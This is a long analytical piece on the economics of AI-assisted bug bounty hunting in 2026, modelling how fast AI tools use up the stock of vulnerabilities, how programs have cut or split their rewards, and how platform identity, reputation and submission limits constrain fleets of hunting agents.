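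Average age also reacts slowly. In the worked example without company searches, it is 20 months when hunting speeds up, 19 months a quarter later, and 12 months after a year. A better measure is the share of finds in code written after hunting sped up. That share reaches 17% after three months, 37% after six and 71% after a year. A company could calculate it from its repair records, since developers often trace a flaw back to the change that introduced it.

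Some of the bugs that companies have announced in 2026 are more than a decade old. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes flaws that were 15 and 20 years old, and Google found one in Chrome that was 13. But companies publicise their oldest finds, so these examples show only that some old bugs were still undiscovered when the search began.

#### Finds per dollar of computing

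If the same model finds fewer flaws each time on the same budget, the stock of flaws it can find is shrinking. The Internet Governance Project cites a Mythos scan of OpenBSD that took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If several dozen means 36, each finding cost at most $556. If a repeat next year produced nine findings for the same money, each would cost at most $2,222.

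This could be missed by looking only at the number of findings. An operator who spent $80,000 on the second scan might again report about 36 flaws, and an outsider would see no change. Schneier expects roughly this pattern, with AI tools removing the obvious flaws first and using more computing power on the subtle ones that remain.

#### Repeat scans of the same code

Suppose a scan finds 100 flaws, the company repairs them all, and an identical scan then finds 60 more. Each scan seems to catch about 40% of what is there. With *n₁* finds in the first scan and *n₂* in the second, the usual estimate is:

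**original stock ≈ n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂)**

That gives 250 flaws at the start and 90 after both scans. If the second scan had found 95, the estimate would be 2,000 at the start and about 1,800 after both scans.

Firefox comes closest to a real test of depletion. An early scan with Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws that Mozilla fixed, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mythos then found 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in April. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 after Mozilla's engineers had run several generations of models over the code.

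Putting 271 and 81 into the formula gives 387 flaws at the start and only 35 left. That can't be right, because Firefox 159, which came out in late October, fixed 167 flaws, only 41 of which OpenAI had reported. The formula assumes two equal scans, but these used different models and probably very different amounts of computing. It also leaves out flaws that neither model could find. Repeat scans can therefore show that one model is running out of flaws it can find, but the next model may be able to find a new set.

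The curl project gives another reason not to assume that few bugs remain when searches find little. Stenberg said that Mythos found a single low-severity flaw in its first scan of curl. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits then spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues, but Stenberg told the project's mailing list in June that the maintainers treated only one as a confirmed vulnerability. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Aisle said curl's "easy bugs are long gone". In June, the maintainers expected about 30 confirmed vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, but by November they had 81.

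### Companies now search first

In the model, the outsiders' share of all finds is *h*/(*h* + *d*), regardless of how many bugs remain undiscovered. The credits in companies' release notes can therefore be used to estimate how hard the companies are searching.

| Release | Flaws fixed | Reported by outsiders | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, all April 2026 releases | 423 | 41 | 10% |
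| Chrome 149, June 2026 | 429 | 58 | 14% |
| Firefox 159, October 2026 | 167 | 24, plus 41 from OpenAI | 14%, or 39% with OpenAI |

The April figures come from Mozilla, the Chrome figures from Particle.news' *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities in Single Update* (2026), and the October figures from Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Excluding OpenAI's reports, outsiders' shares were well below the 25% in the worked example. By early June, outsiders had received about $209,000 for the 58 Chrome flaws they reported, or about $3,600 per flaw, and some rewards may still have been pending.

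The 41 Firefox flaws from outsiders in April still exceeded the number Mozilla fixed from all sources in any month of 2025, which ranged from 17 to 31, according to figures collected by the software developer Willison (2026). This fits the model, which predicts that outsiders will find a smaller share of a much larger total in the first months of a surge. Outsiders face more difficulty later, when fewer undiscovered bugs remain and their share is still low.

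Mozilla built its system on the machines it already used for fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until something breaks. Each agent gets one file, looks for a flaw in it, and has to write a test that triggers the flaw. The system compares the result with known issues before an engineer sees it. Mozilla's engineers can switch to a new model as soon as they get access, and OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied their models for free.

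Repairs take much more work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring, and the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering time on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. A company can devote only so much engineering time to fixes, which may limit *d* even if computing becomes nearly free.

Other vendors have done the same. Google's *chrome stronger with every update* describes how the company has used language models in Chrome security since 2023 and built an agent system around Gemini in early 2026. Microsoft (2026) said in May that it had found a larger share of that month's flaws itself than in earlier months, many of them with AI. Some of the flaws were in code that its engineers had already studied closely.

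Vendors of closed-source software have a further advantage because outsiders can't read the code. In Otto's article, Dustin Childs of TrendAI says AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. Microsoft's agents can read the source. For open-source software, the company and outsiders see the same code, and the company's main advantage is that it can act on its own reports without waiting for anyone to accept them.

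#### Catching flaws before release

A company can also find flaws before customers receive the code, and so keep them out of the stock. If it catches a fraction *q* of new flaws this way, the inflow falls from *f* to *f*(1 − *q*). In the example with *d* at 0.60, catching half would cut the outsiders' long-run finds from 250 a month to 125.

Mozilla said in May that it planned to scan each change to Firefox as programmers submit it. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) also gives Mozilla's automated tools seven days to find a flaw first, after some hunters had reported flaws shortly before the tools found them. XBOW, which built one of the most successful hackbots, has decided to concentrate on customers who want their software tested before release, which also reduces the number of flaws left for other hackbots.

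### New code, including the code that AI writes

If companies and outsiders eventually clear the existing undiscovered bugs, the income of a fleet of AI agents will depend on how quickly new ones appear. AI could speed this up, because programmers who use it can write far more code. Schneier thinks software that people generate on demand is generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because AI tools write insecure code and partly because their users don't know enough about security to notice.

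Some AI-written programs are copies of established ones, and the copies can have flaws of their own. Stenberg reports that a set of agents recently converted curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, for a stated cost of $8,600. Rust prevents many memory errors, but Stenberg, who opposes a rewrite, estimates that it would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026. The other 67 came from mistakes possible in either language.

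If AI doubles the amount of new code and each line is as likely to contain a flaw as before, the outsiders' long-run finds rise from 250 to 500 a month with *d* at 0.60. If checks before release then catch half of the new flaws, finds return to 250, and if they catch 80%, finds fall to 100. Companies that use AI to write code often use it to check code too, so the two effects could largely cancel out. I don't know which will be larger, and the answer may differ between a browser maker and a small online shop.

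The extra code adds to a fleet's income only when it goes into a product whose owner pays for bug reports, and much of it never will. For example, a spreadsheet tool that an employee generates and deletes within a week has no bounty program, and outsiders usually can't see it.

**Repairs as a source of flaws.** Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, many people with AI tools examine them for mistakes and omissions. Sometimes there are some to find. In a test of AI-written patches that the Internet Governance Project describes, about 20% of those from even the best system passed every automated check but were still wrong. If a fraction *r* of all repairs leave or create a flaw, the outsiders' long-run finds become:

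**f × h ÷ [(h + d) × (1 − r)]**

With *r* at 20%, the 250 finds a month rise to 313. A company whose engineers review its patches should have a lower *r*, and at 5% the figure is 263. Bad repairs would raise a fleet's income, but not nearly enough to offset the income lost to a company's own search.

### Thacker's forecast so far

In *AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty*, published on February 24, 2026, the bug hunter Joseph Thacker expected hunters to submit twice as many bugs to the platforms in 2026 as in 2025. Companies would then start running hackbots on their own software, and reports would dwindle over the following year or two. Thacker thought bug bounties would survive, but that earning a good living from them would become much harder.

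The surge has arrived roughly when expected. Submissions to both HackerOne and Immunefi have more than doubled from a year earlier. By May, Stenberg was seeing reports at twice the 2025 rate, even though curl no longer paid for them.

There is little sign of the decline yet. HackerOne's October volume was slightly below its September peak, but the change is too small to mean much. Also in October, Stenberg expected no relief for several months. Thacker predicted the decline would come by 2027 or 2028, so the prediction could still be right.

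Company hackbots, which Thacker gave as the cause of the decline, came early. By April, Mozilla's own staff and tools were already finding most of Firefox's flaws. If every company searched that hard, outsiders' finds would fall within months, according to the model. One likely reason they haven't fallen is that most companies with bounty programs lack Mozilla's engineers and its free access to the best AI models. Hunters have also been getting better AI models, which raises *h* and hides the effect.

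Counts of new, accepted flaws in paid programs may be a better measure than the number of reports, because they would show a decline in earnings sooner. When Bugcrowd had an influx of hunters in 2020, valid reports to public programs more than tripled, while the number of distinct flaws hardly changed. As the stock of undiscovered bugs shrinks, many agents could similarly report the same few remaining flaws. Submissions might then stay near their record for a year after earnings had collapsed.

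### How depletion changes the bounty pool

The stock-and-inflow model can turn the middle estimate of the reachable pool, $93 million a year, into a rough forecast. The estimate rests mostly on payments made before agents arrived in large numbers, so it seems fair to match it to the 1,000 finds a month in the worked example. The next table shows the effect of raising *h* from 0.05 to 0.20, assuming companies keep paying the same average reward.

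| Companies' own discovery rate (*d*) | First year | Second year | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $199M | $103M | $93M |
| 0.10 | $146M | $64M | $62M |
| 0.60 | $60M | $23M | $23M |

Nobody has measured *d* for the market as a whole. Browser makers are clearly at the high end, and most small programs on HackerOne are probably near the low end. But the hundred largest programs pay 63% of HackerOne's bounty money, and large companies are the most likely to run their own agents. So a long-run pool between $23 million and $62 million seems more likely to me than one that stays at $93 million. A steady supply of better models or a boom in new code could prove that wrong.

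A smaller pool reduces a fleet's profit much more than its gross income. If rivals have the equivalent of 780 agents and each agent costs $60,000 a year, the formula for maximum profit gives $7.9 million with a $93 million pool and $1.1 million with a $62 million pool. If rivals have 1,200 agents, no fleet can make a profit from a $62 million pool until some of those rivals give up.

Bug hunters have traditionally responded to depletion by moving to other programs. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied public programs on HackerOne in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (2017) and found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one program. The chance of finding another fell faster than the rewards rose, so hunters had good reason to switch to newly launched programs, where nobody had yet found the easy flaws.

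A fleet can make that switch within hours of a launch. But the company can also run an agent before it opens the program. If its software starts with 500 flaws that agents can find and its own scan removes 60% of them, 200 are left for outsiders on the first day. At $966 each, they are worth about $193,000 to all competing fleets combined, instead of $483,000.

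## Forecasting how programs will change their rewards

The estimates so far hold the average reward constant while the number of flaws changes. But companies set their own rewards, and many changed them in 2026. An agent that made money at the old rates could lose money at the new ones, even if it found just as many flaws.

### What a report is worth to the buyer

A bounty buys the company something only if its own staff and tools would have missed the flaw. The company must also pay people to check all the reports that turn out to be worthless. Let *V* be the value of a fix, *t* the chance that the company would soon have found the flaw anyway, *k* the cost of checking one report, and *a* the acceptance rate. The most the company can pay per accepted report without losing money is:

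**highest worthwhile bounty = V × (1 − t) − k/a**

Suppose a fix is worth $5,000, the company would have found 20% of such flaws itself, checking each report costs $100, and one report in four is accepted. The company can pay up to $4,000 − $400 = $3,600 for an accepted report. If its tools improve until they find 80% of these flaws, and the acceptance rate drops to 15%, the most it can pay falls to $1,000 − $667 = $333, even though the flaw is as dangerous as before. For a rare flaw with a fix worth $50,000, which the tools would find only 5% of the time, the company could still pay almost $47,000.

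If the tools find 90% of the common flaws, the result is negative, so the company should pay nothing for reports of them. It might do better to stop accepting these reports, since even free ones cost money to check.

Attackers have the same tools, which pushes rewards up. Kara Sprague of HackerOne told Help Net Security that cheaper discovery could make it more costly to leave a medium-severity flaw unfixed. If that doubled the value of the common fix to $10,000, the company could pay up to $1,333, still much less than the original $3,600.

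Pesoli and colleagues call the study of such trade-offs "bugonomics". They separate the cost of producing a report from its price, which also depends on how useful and scarce the report is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk, and the buyer's alternatives. Anthropic's free scanning of curl, which Stenberg describes, is one such alternative. Pesoli and colleagues expect unproven suspicions to become cheap, and reports with proof of impact, tests and a patch to become more important, because maintainers' time is now the scarce resource. They argue for this forecast without calculating prices, since their equations add up costs and do not model supply and demand.

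The same paper helps explain why the largest rewards haven't fallen. In 2024, the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for attacks that used unpatched flaws to break into iPhones, and up to $5 million for attacks on Android. Those prices are for exclusive, working attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with bounties. But someone who can break into a phone has potential buyers besides the bounty program, which probably isn't true of someone who finds a missing permission check in a small web shop.

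### The changes of 2026

| Date | Program | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | curl | Ended its bounty |
| March 27 | Internet Bug Bounty | Stopped taking new submissions |
| April 30 | Google, Chrome | Cut most standard rewards |
| April 30 | Google, Android | Raised the top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million |
| May 12 | Turso | Announced the end of its bounty |
| May 15 | GitHub | Replaced cash with merchandise for low-risk findings |
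| May 31 | TYPO3 | Ended rewards for flaws in extensions |
| July 27 | GitHub | Introduced separate public and invitation-only rates |
| September 9 | TYPO3 | Ended all rewards |
| October 1 | Google, open-source software | Stopped taking reports of product flaws |

Turso makes a database, and TYPO3 is an open-source system for running websites. HackerOne runs the Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded program for open-source software. The dates for Turso, GitHub (May) and Google's announcement (April) come from IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, has also suspended its payments, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

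Google's April changes closely follow the buyer's reasoning. The base reward for a memory safety flaw in Chrome is now $500, with multipliers for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit, and researchers noticed that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google explained that its own tools can now describe a bug and suggest a fix, so it wants short reports with little more than a way to reproduce the flaw. A full chain of exploits against Chrome still earns up to $250,000. On Android, Google is prioritizing kinds of flaws that are harder for AI tools to find. The reward for extracting data from a phone's secure chip rose from $250,000 to $375,000.

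GitHub has similarly split researchers since July 27, paying fixed amounts that depend on whether they belong to its invitation-only program. The old guidelines in GitHub's *Rewards Structure* offered $10,000 to $20,000 for a high-severity flaw and $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical one.

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
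| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for the higher rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. If an agent finds ten high-severity flaws in a year and its operator qualifies after the second, it would earn $170,000, which is within the $100,000 to $200,000 that the old guidelines would have paid. An agent that finds only one such flaw would earn $5,000 instead of at least $10,000. The new rates therefore have little effect on a strong agent's income but cut a weak agent's by half or more.

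A company can also pay less for some findings without changing its listed reward amounts. In March, Mozilla restricted Firefox's top category to attacks that take over the browser's parent process, which runs outside the protective sandbox. Mozilla also plans to put graphics code in its own sandbox on every operating system, so graphics flaws that once counted as full sandbox escapes now belong in a lower category. GitHub's May change had a similar effect, because a finding that leads to a fix but shows no significant security impact now earns GitHub merchandise rather than money.

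### Three different reasons for cutting back

In their notices about these changes, programs cite an excess of genuine findings and a lack of money, as well as "AI slop", meaning convincing reports of flaws that don't exist or don't matter. Press coverage often blames slop for all of the changes. The reason matters for a forecast because a program that closed over false reports could start paying again once it had a better filter.

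#### False reports

Turso complained that a worthless report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read. Curl also ended its bounty, launched in April 2019, because of junk reports. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Nextcloud blames a high number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, notes that Google warned of invented bugs and low-impact issues in March. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Google said in October that the vast majority of automated submissions to its open-source program were invalid.

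False reports raise *k*/*a* in the buyer's formula, which is the cost of checking per accepted report. If each check costs $100, a company spends $400 per accepted report when it accepts 25% of reports, and $2,000 when it accepts 5%. Requiring a working demonstration helps reduce this cost because a program can test one quickly. Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder told IT Brew that worthless reports can't include a good demonstration.

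Some of these programs may therefore come back. Nextcloud describes its suspension as temporary, and Google has promised an update on its open-source program in the first quarter of 2027. Google still accepts reports of supply chain flaws there and has told hunters to try its other programs in the meantime. An agent that confirms its findings could benefit if better filters removed its less careful competitors.

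#### Too many true reports

Slop was probably not the main reason the Internet Bug Bounty paused, although IT Brew lists it among the programs that closed because of slop, because the program paid only for flaws that the maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and published. HackerOne (2026) attributed the pause to AI shifting the balance between finding flaws and open-source projects' capacity to fix them. The program gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, a ratio that made sense when finding the flaw was the harder part.

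On February 12, less than two weeks after curl's bounty ended, Stenberg (2026, *Daniel's week*) wrote that reports had become less frequent but that it was too early to draw conclusions. By April they were more frequent than ever, and 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024 (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). In May, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). The maintainers took a summer break from reports until August 3 and delayed their next release by two weeks to deal with whatever had piled up (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*).

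The reports may have improved for reasons other than the end of the bounty, because more capable models came out in February and curl moved from HackerOne to GitHub and back within about a month. Either way, curl now gets more genuine reports for free than its maintainers can comfortably handle, so it has little reason to start paying again.

Even accurate duplicates add to the load. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and that the average report is three times as long.

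#### Budgets

TYPO3 said it was ending its program in September because it had already spent its 2026 bounty budget and its security team could no longer handle the growing number of reports, many of low to medium severity and some duplicates. It has set aside no bounty money for the coming years.

Agents can't raise their combined income from a fixed budget by finding more flaws. If a project has $60,000 for the year and pays $1,000 per flaw, the money lasts six months at ten accepted reports a month and three months at twenty. Hunters collect $60,000 in total either way, but at the faster rate they have to report flaws sooner to be paid.

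Crowdfunded rewards also depend on the number of sponsors. Older slides from the Internet Bug Bounty give the example of 50 sponsors paying $500 each for a critical flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption software package. The finder gets $20,000 of the $25,000 total. With 10 sponsors, the total would be $5,000 and the finder would get $4,000, which is 80% less for an equally serious flaw.

Like Salesforce, some of these programs honoured the old terms for reports filed before a change. TYPO3 kept paying for extension flaws reported before the May deadline, and GitHub applied its old rates to everything filed before July 27.

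### How hunters respond to lower pay

A company that lowers its rewards needs to know how many reports it will lose. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of supply, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 10% cut in rewards would reduce reports by about 2%.

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) made the first academic estimate of how bug hunters respond to the size of bounties. They used HackerOne's records of over 50,000 valid reports to public and private paid programs from August 2014 to January 2020. Their regression uses the logarithm of a program's average bounty, along with its age, speed of repair, industry, revenue and number of Twitter followers, to predict how many valid reports it gets each month. The coefficient on this logarithm is about 0.79. The median program received four valid reports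 a month, so its elasticity is 0.79 ÷ 4, or about 0.2. Comparing each program only with itself over time lowers the coefficient to 0.68 and the elasticity to 0.17.

By this estimate, the median program would receive about half a report less per month if it halved its bounty. Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters care a lot about experience, reputation and doing good, which is good news for small companies. Ng worked at HackerOne, which also stands to benefit from this conclusion.

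The true elasticity is probably higher. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that their data doesn't include severity. Severe flaws pay more and take longer to find, so a program that buys mostly severe flaws will have a high average bounty and few reports, which makes higher bounties look less effective than they are. The study used statistical instruments to correct for reverse causation in the number of new programs and the speed of repairs, but not in the bounty itself. If companies raise rewards when they receive fewer reports, that would also hide some of the bounty's effect.

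Google's July 2024 reward increase gave Wang and colleagues a cleaner test. They compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after, using 957 flaws reported by 487 researchers. Two other Google programs, whose rewards stayed the same, showed no significant change.

| Kind of flaw | Flaws per month | Reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 before, 15.3 after | Average $2,292 before, $7,558 after | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
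| Exceptional report quality | 1.5 before, 4.7 after | Average $5,064 before, $13,017 after | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Most sensitive targets | 3 more than before | Maximum $31,337 before, $101,010 after | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The categories overlap, and the last two have wide intervals because they contain few flaws. The 7.24 shouldn't be taken as exact, but even the low end of its interval is far above Sridhar and Ng's estimate. The averages also cover only rewards that were paid, so they rose partly because hunters moved to more valuable targets.

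Reversing the increases in the table gives a rough estimate of the effect of cuts. A 70% cut in the average reward for severe flaws would reduce the number reported by 36%, while a 61% cut for exceptional reports would reduce the number of those by 68%. Hunters may not respond to cuts as they do to rises. If they do, a company could save money on routine flaws without losing many reports, but would lose most of its best reports if it cut the top rewards. The changes Google and GitHub made in 2026 are consistent with this.

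### Whether agents would respond in the same way

Both studies measured human researchers. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who report flaws they come across by chance and barely respond to pay, while a smaller group of professionals goes where rewards are higher. An agent's operator resembles a professional but also has to pay for computing every month.

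A single agent's response to lower rewards is close to all or nothing. FireCompass's agent needed $789 per accepted report to cover its costs for the quarter. Its operator would still profit after a cut from $1,090 to $800, and so would have no reason to stop, but would lose money in any similar quarter after a cut to $700.

How the whole market responds to a cut in rewards depends on how hard companies search for flaws themselves. Suppose operators keep adding agents until the next one would only break even. Each agent's finds are proportional to the stock of undiscovered flaws, so if rewards halve, the stock has to double before agents can break even again. The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which new code adds 1,000 flaws a month and, before the cut, outsiders find 20% of the stock each month.

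| Companies' own discovery rate (*d*) | Stock at which agents break even, before and after | Outsiders' monthly finds, before and after | Outsiders' yearly income, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 → 10,000 | 1,000 → 1,000 | $93M → $46.5M |
| 0.10 | 3,333 → 6,667 | 667 → 333 | $62M → $15.5M |
| 0.60 | 1,250 → 2,500 | 250 → 0 | $23M → $0 |

If companies don't search, some agents leave, the stock of unfound flaws builds up, and the remaining agents eventually find as many flaws as before. The long-run elasticity is zero, even lower than Sridhar and Ng's estimate for people. If companies find 60% of the stock each month, their own search keeps it below 1,667 flaws. Agents would need 2,500, so every agent that has to cover its costs leaves permanently.

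Cheaper computing could cancel the effect. The break-even stock is proportional to an agent's cost divided by the average reward, so it stays the same if both halve. But cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of human checking.

Some operators would also keep searching at a loss. XBOW and FireCompass wanted leaderboard positions to help sell their products, and curl's reporters keep submitting reports without a bounty. As with the hobbyists in the older data, pay has little effect on how much they search. An agent that has to pay for its own servers would compete with them for whatever rewards remained.

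### Collapse, split or rebound

The closures could be the start of a general collapse of public bounties. Shubham Shah, chief research officer at Searchlight Cyber, told IT Brew that talented hunters may lose motivation if platforms handle the flood of reports badly, and that companies are already learning of serious flaws too late. If the best hunters left, public programs would get even less for their money, and more might close.

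But most of the programs that stopped paying cover open-source software, where anyone can run a scanner on the code and a small team often has to check the results. HackerOne's payouts are still growing, and Google expects its own to rise despite the Chrome cuts. If bounties collapsed only for open-source projects, agents would lose many targets but probably not much of the available bounty money.

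Sprague instead thinks routine medium-severity bugs will likely earn less, while findings that take deeper investigation may hold their value or earn more. She says programs on the platforms already pay more for critical and novel findings, and less or nothing for low-severity issues and anything a tool can find automatically. HackerOne profits from a market that still needs skilled people, but the reward tables at Google and GitHub support her forecast.

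The flaws that earn high bounties may not stay rare, however. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, so competition for those bugs is growing too. Google will also publish reports filed on or after December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more from its main program. The reports can appear 30 days after the fix, and Google wants both people and agents to learn from them. Many hackbots could therefore be using a technique by summer that first earned a hunter $10,000 this winter.

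The remaining possibility is that rewards rebound, as agents use up the easy flaws and companies pay more to attract searches for the hard ones. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that discoveries will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing. A commenter who works on HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, thinks the project is clearing a long backlog of old bugs and might get fewer reports afterwards. Older data gives this some support. Sridhar and Ng found that programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, and HackerOne has found that bounties rise as programs get older.

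There is no sign of a rebound yet. HackerOne's Lee expects reports to keep climbing "for the foreseeable future", according to Ng. Even after the easy flaws ran out, a company could run its own agents on new code instead of paying outsiders to do it, so the higher rewards would go mainly to flaws its agents missed.

Over the next year or two, programs seem most likely to split their rewards, which lets them save money on common flaws without driving away their best hunters. Two of the largest technology companies have already done this. The split is bad for most hackbots, because companies can also cheaply find the flaws that hackbots find cheaply.

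### One agent with rewards halved

Halving the average bounty from $1,090 to $545 would have turned FireCompass's estimated profit of $5,700 for the quarter into a loss of $4,600. Its 19 accepted reports would have earned about $10,400, against $15,000 in costs.

To break even at the lower rate, the agent would need 28 accepted reports instead of 14. With the same 77 genuine finds, that would require a collision rate of at most 64%, and the actual rate was 75%. Alternatively, it could break even if its costs fell by 31%. That seems achievable if the $15,000 is nearly all for computing, but not if much of it pays for human review.

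Thacker and JD could absorb a larger fall in rewards. If all their bounties halved, their yearly gross would drop from $92,000–$128,000 to $46,000–$64,000. They would still make a profit if they spent only hundreds of dollars on tokens for every few thousand in bounties, but would roughly break even if they spent as much as FireCompass. Their income might fall less in a split market, since programs rated 70% of their findings high or critical.

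A single valuable find could also make FireCompass's quarter profitable. If 18 of the 19 reports earned $545 each, the other would have to earn $5,190 for the agent to break even. If that report were a high-severity flaw, the agent would lose $190 at GitHub's public rate and make $14,810 at the invitation-only rate.

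## Allowing for limits on who may submit and how often

Lower rewards reduce what each accepted report earns, but platforms and companies also restrict how many reports a hunter can file. Most of these limits apply to a person or an account, so an operator can't raise them by adding agents. On any one platform:

**yearly gross ≤ people × reports each may file × acceptance rate × average bounty**

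### One verified account per person

Since August 2026, HackerOne has accepted bounty submissions only from people who have verified their identity. Hunters already had to do this to get paid, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, but an operator could file reports first and verify their identity when a reward was due.

According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, hunters must photograph a physical document, such as a passport, and may also have to take a selfie. The name must match the one on their tax form. Each person can verify only one profile and must renew the verification every year. HackerOne permanently bans anyone who gets another person or a service to complete the check for them.

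Other platforms have similar rules. Bugcrowd introduced identity checks for its managed bounty programs in May. Every report there must now come through a browser that has passed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to confirm that a human is present. Immunefi's *Rules* prohibit multiple accounts and false identity information. If someone opens several accounts to get around its submission limits, Immunefi bans all the accounts.

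A fleet therefore can't have more accounts on a platform than it has real people behind it. HackerOne's top researcher earned about $1.08 million in twelve months. The fleet of 413 agents in the earlier example grossed $45.2 million, so it would need 42 people whose accounts each earned that much. It could need fewer people if each account earned more, because the identity rules don't cap an account's earnings.

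The main gap in these limits is that an agent can work under a verified person's name. That person is still accountable for the reports, and banning their account would stop every agent that files through it.

### Reputation requirements

HackerOne also measures the quality of a hunter's past reports with a score called signal. According to its *Restricted from Submissions*, each program can set a minimum signal from −1.0 to 7.0, based on the hunter's last 365 days.

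Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, set its minimum signal score at 1.0 after receiving over 30 reports in a month. It initially let newcomers submit a few reports, but since February 19 it has barred anyone without a signal score from its HackerOne program. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), people without a score should contact the security team on Slack.

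Whether FireCompass's agent meets Node.js' minimum signal could depend on how its failed reports were classified. If signal is roughly the average change in reputation per decided report, the agent's 19 accepted reports would contribute 133 points and its 58 duplicates up to 116. The other 55 decided reports were informative or not applicable. If all were informative, the agent's signal would be about 1.9, above the minimum. If all were not applicable, it would be −0.2. The agent would meet the minimum only if at most 23 of the 55 were not applicable.

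Many programs still accept some reports from hunters with low signal. HackerOne gives these hunters three trial reports in total, to use across all the programs whose minimum signal they don't meet. An accepted report on any program restores all three, and a duplicate of a confirmed, undisclosed flaw restores one. A hunter who uses all three without success has to wait up to 90 days for more.

Suppose an agent waits for each verdict before filing again, and every duplicate restores the trial it used. The agent would have a 41% chance of running out of trials before getting a report accepted at FireCompass's rates, and a 5% chance at XBOW's. Reports accepted by disclosure programs, which don't pay, also restore trials, so an agent can regain access that way, but it still has to pay for the computing.

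### Caps on the number of reports

In June, Apple introduced a cap on submissions and a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher quota. Bynario, a seven-person security startup in Milan, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025 and five more in 2026 before it reached the limit. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) says the company used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. The limit kept it from reporting one that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple has since contacted Bynario and is reviewing its submissions.

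Immunefi limits new researchers to one report every 24 hours until they have earned their first payment, according to Oyama and colleagues. Bugcrowd and Intigriti base their limits on accuracy. Bugcrowd allows hunters six reports a week if fewer than half of their recent reports were accurate, and new accounts can have only one report awaiting review at a time (*Submission Limit*). Intigriti raises its limit with accuracy, from two open reports for hunters whose reports are valid less than 20% of the time to an unlimited number for those at 80% or above (*Submission limits (open submissions)*).

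With a cap on open reports, income also depends on how quickly the platform reaches a verdict:

**reports per year = open-report limit × 365 ÷ days to a verdict**

The next table applies some of these limits to an agent that has FireCompass's acceptance rate of 12.7% and earns HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090, assuming verdicts take ten days.

| Limit | Reports per year | Accepted reports | Gross earnings |
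|---|---|---|---|
| None, at FireCompass's pace | 600 | 76 | $83,000 |
| Six a week | 312 | 40 | $43,000 |
| Five open at once | 182 | 23 | $25,000 |
| Two open at once | 73 | 9 | $10,000 |

All three limits would put the agent's income below its $60,000 running cost unless it worked on several platforms at once. They would also make a large fleet much harder to staff. At six reports a week and a 12.7% acceptance rate, an operator would need about 1,050 people to gross $45.2 million.

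An operator could respond by filing only the best reports. At FireCompass's pace, about 220 of the 600 reports a year would be closed as informative or not applicable. If the agent could discard all of these, 380 would remain, and the limit would allow it to file 312 of them. The operator would gross about $68,000 instead of $43,000. Removing duplicates would help more, but the operator usually can't tell which flaws rivals have already reported.

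The cap might not apply to this more careful agent. If Bugcrowd counted duplicates as accurate, nearly all of the agent's decided reports would qualify as accurate, and it could soon file reports without a limit. These limits are therefore a serious obstacle for an inaccurate agent but may have little effect on an accurate one.

#### Bans

Some platforms suspend or ban hunters who file too many bad reports. Bugcrowd bans accounts for mass-submitting low-effort reports or for filing ten or more invalid ones. If Bugcrowd counted reports marked "informative" as invalid, an agent with FireCompass's record would reach ten in less than three weeks.

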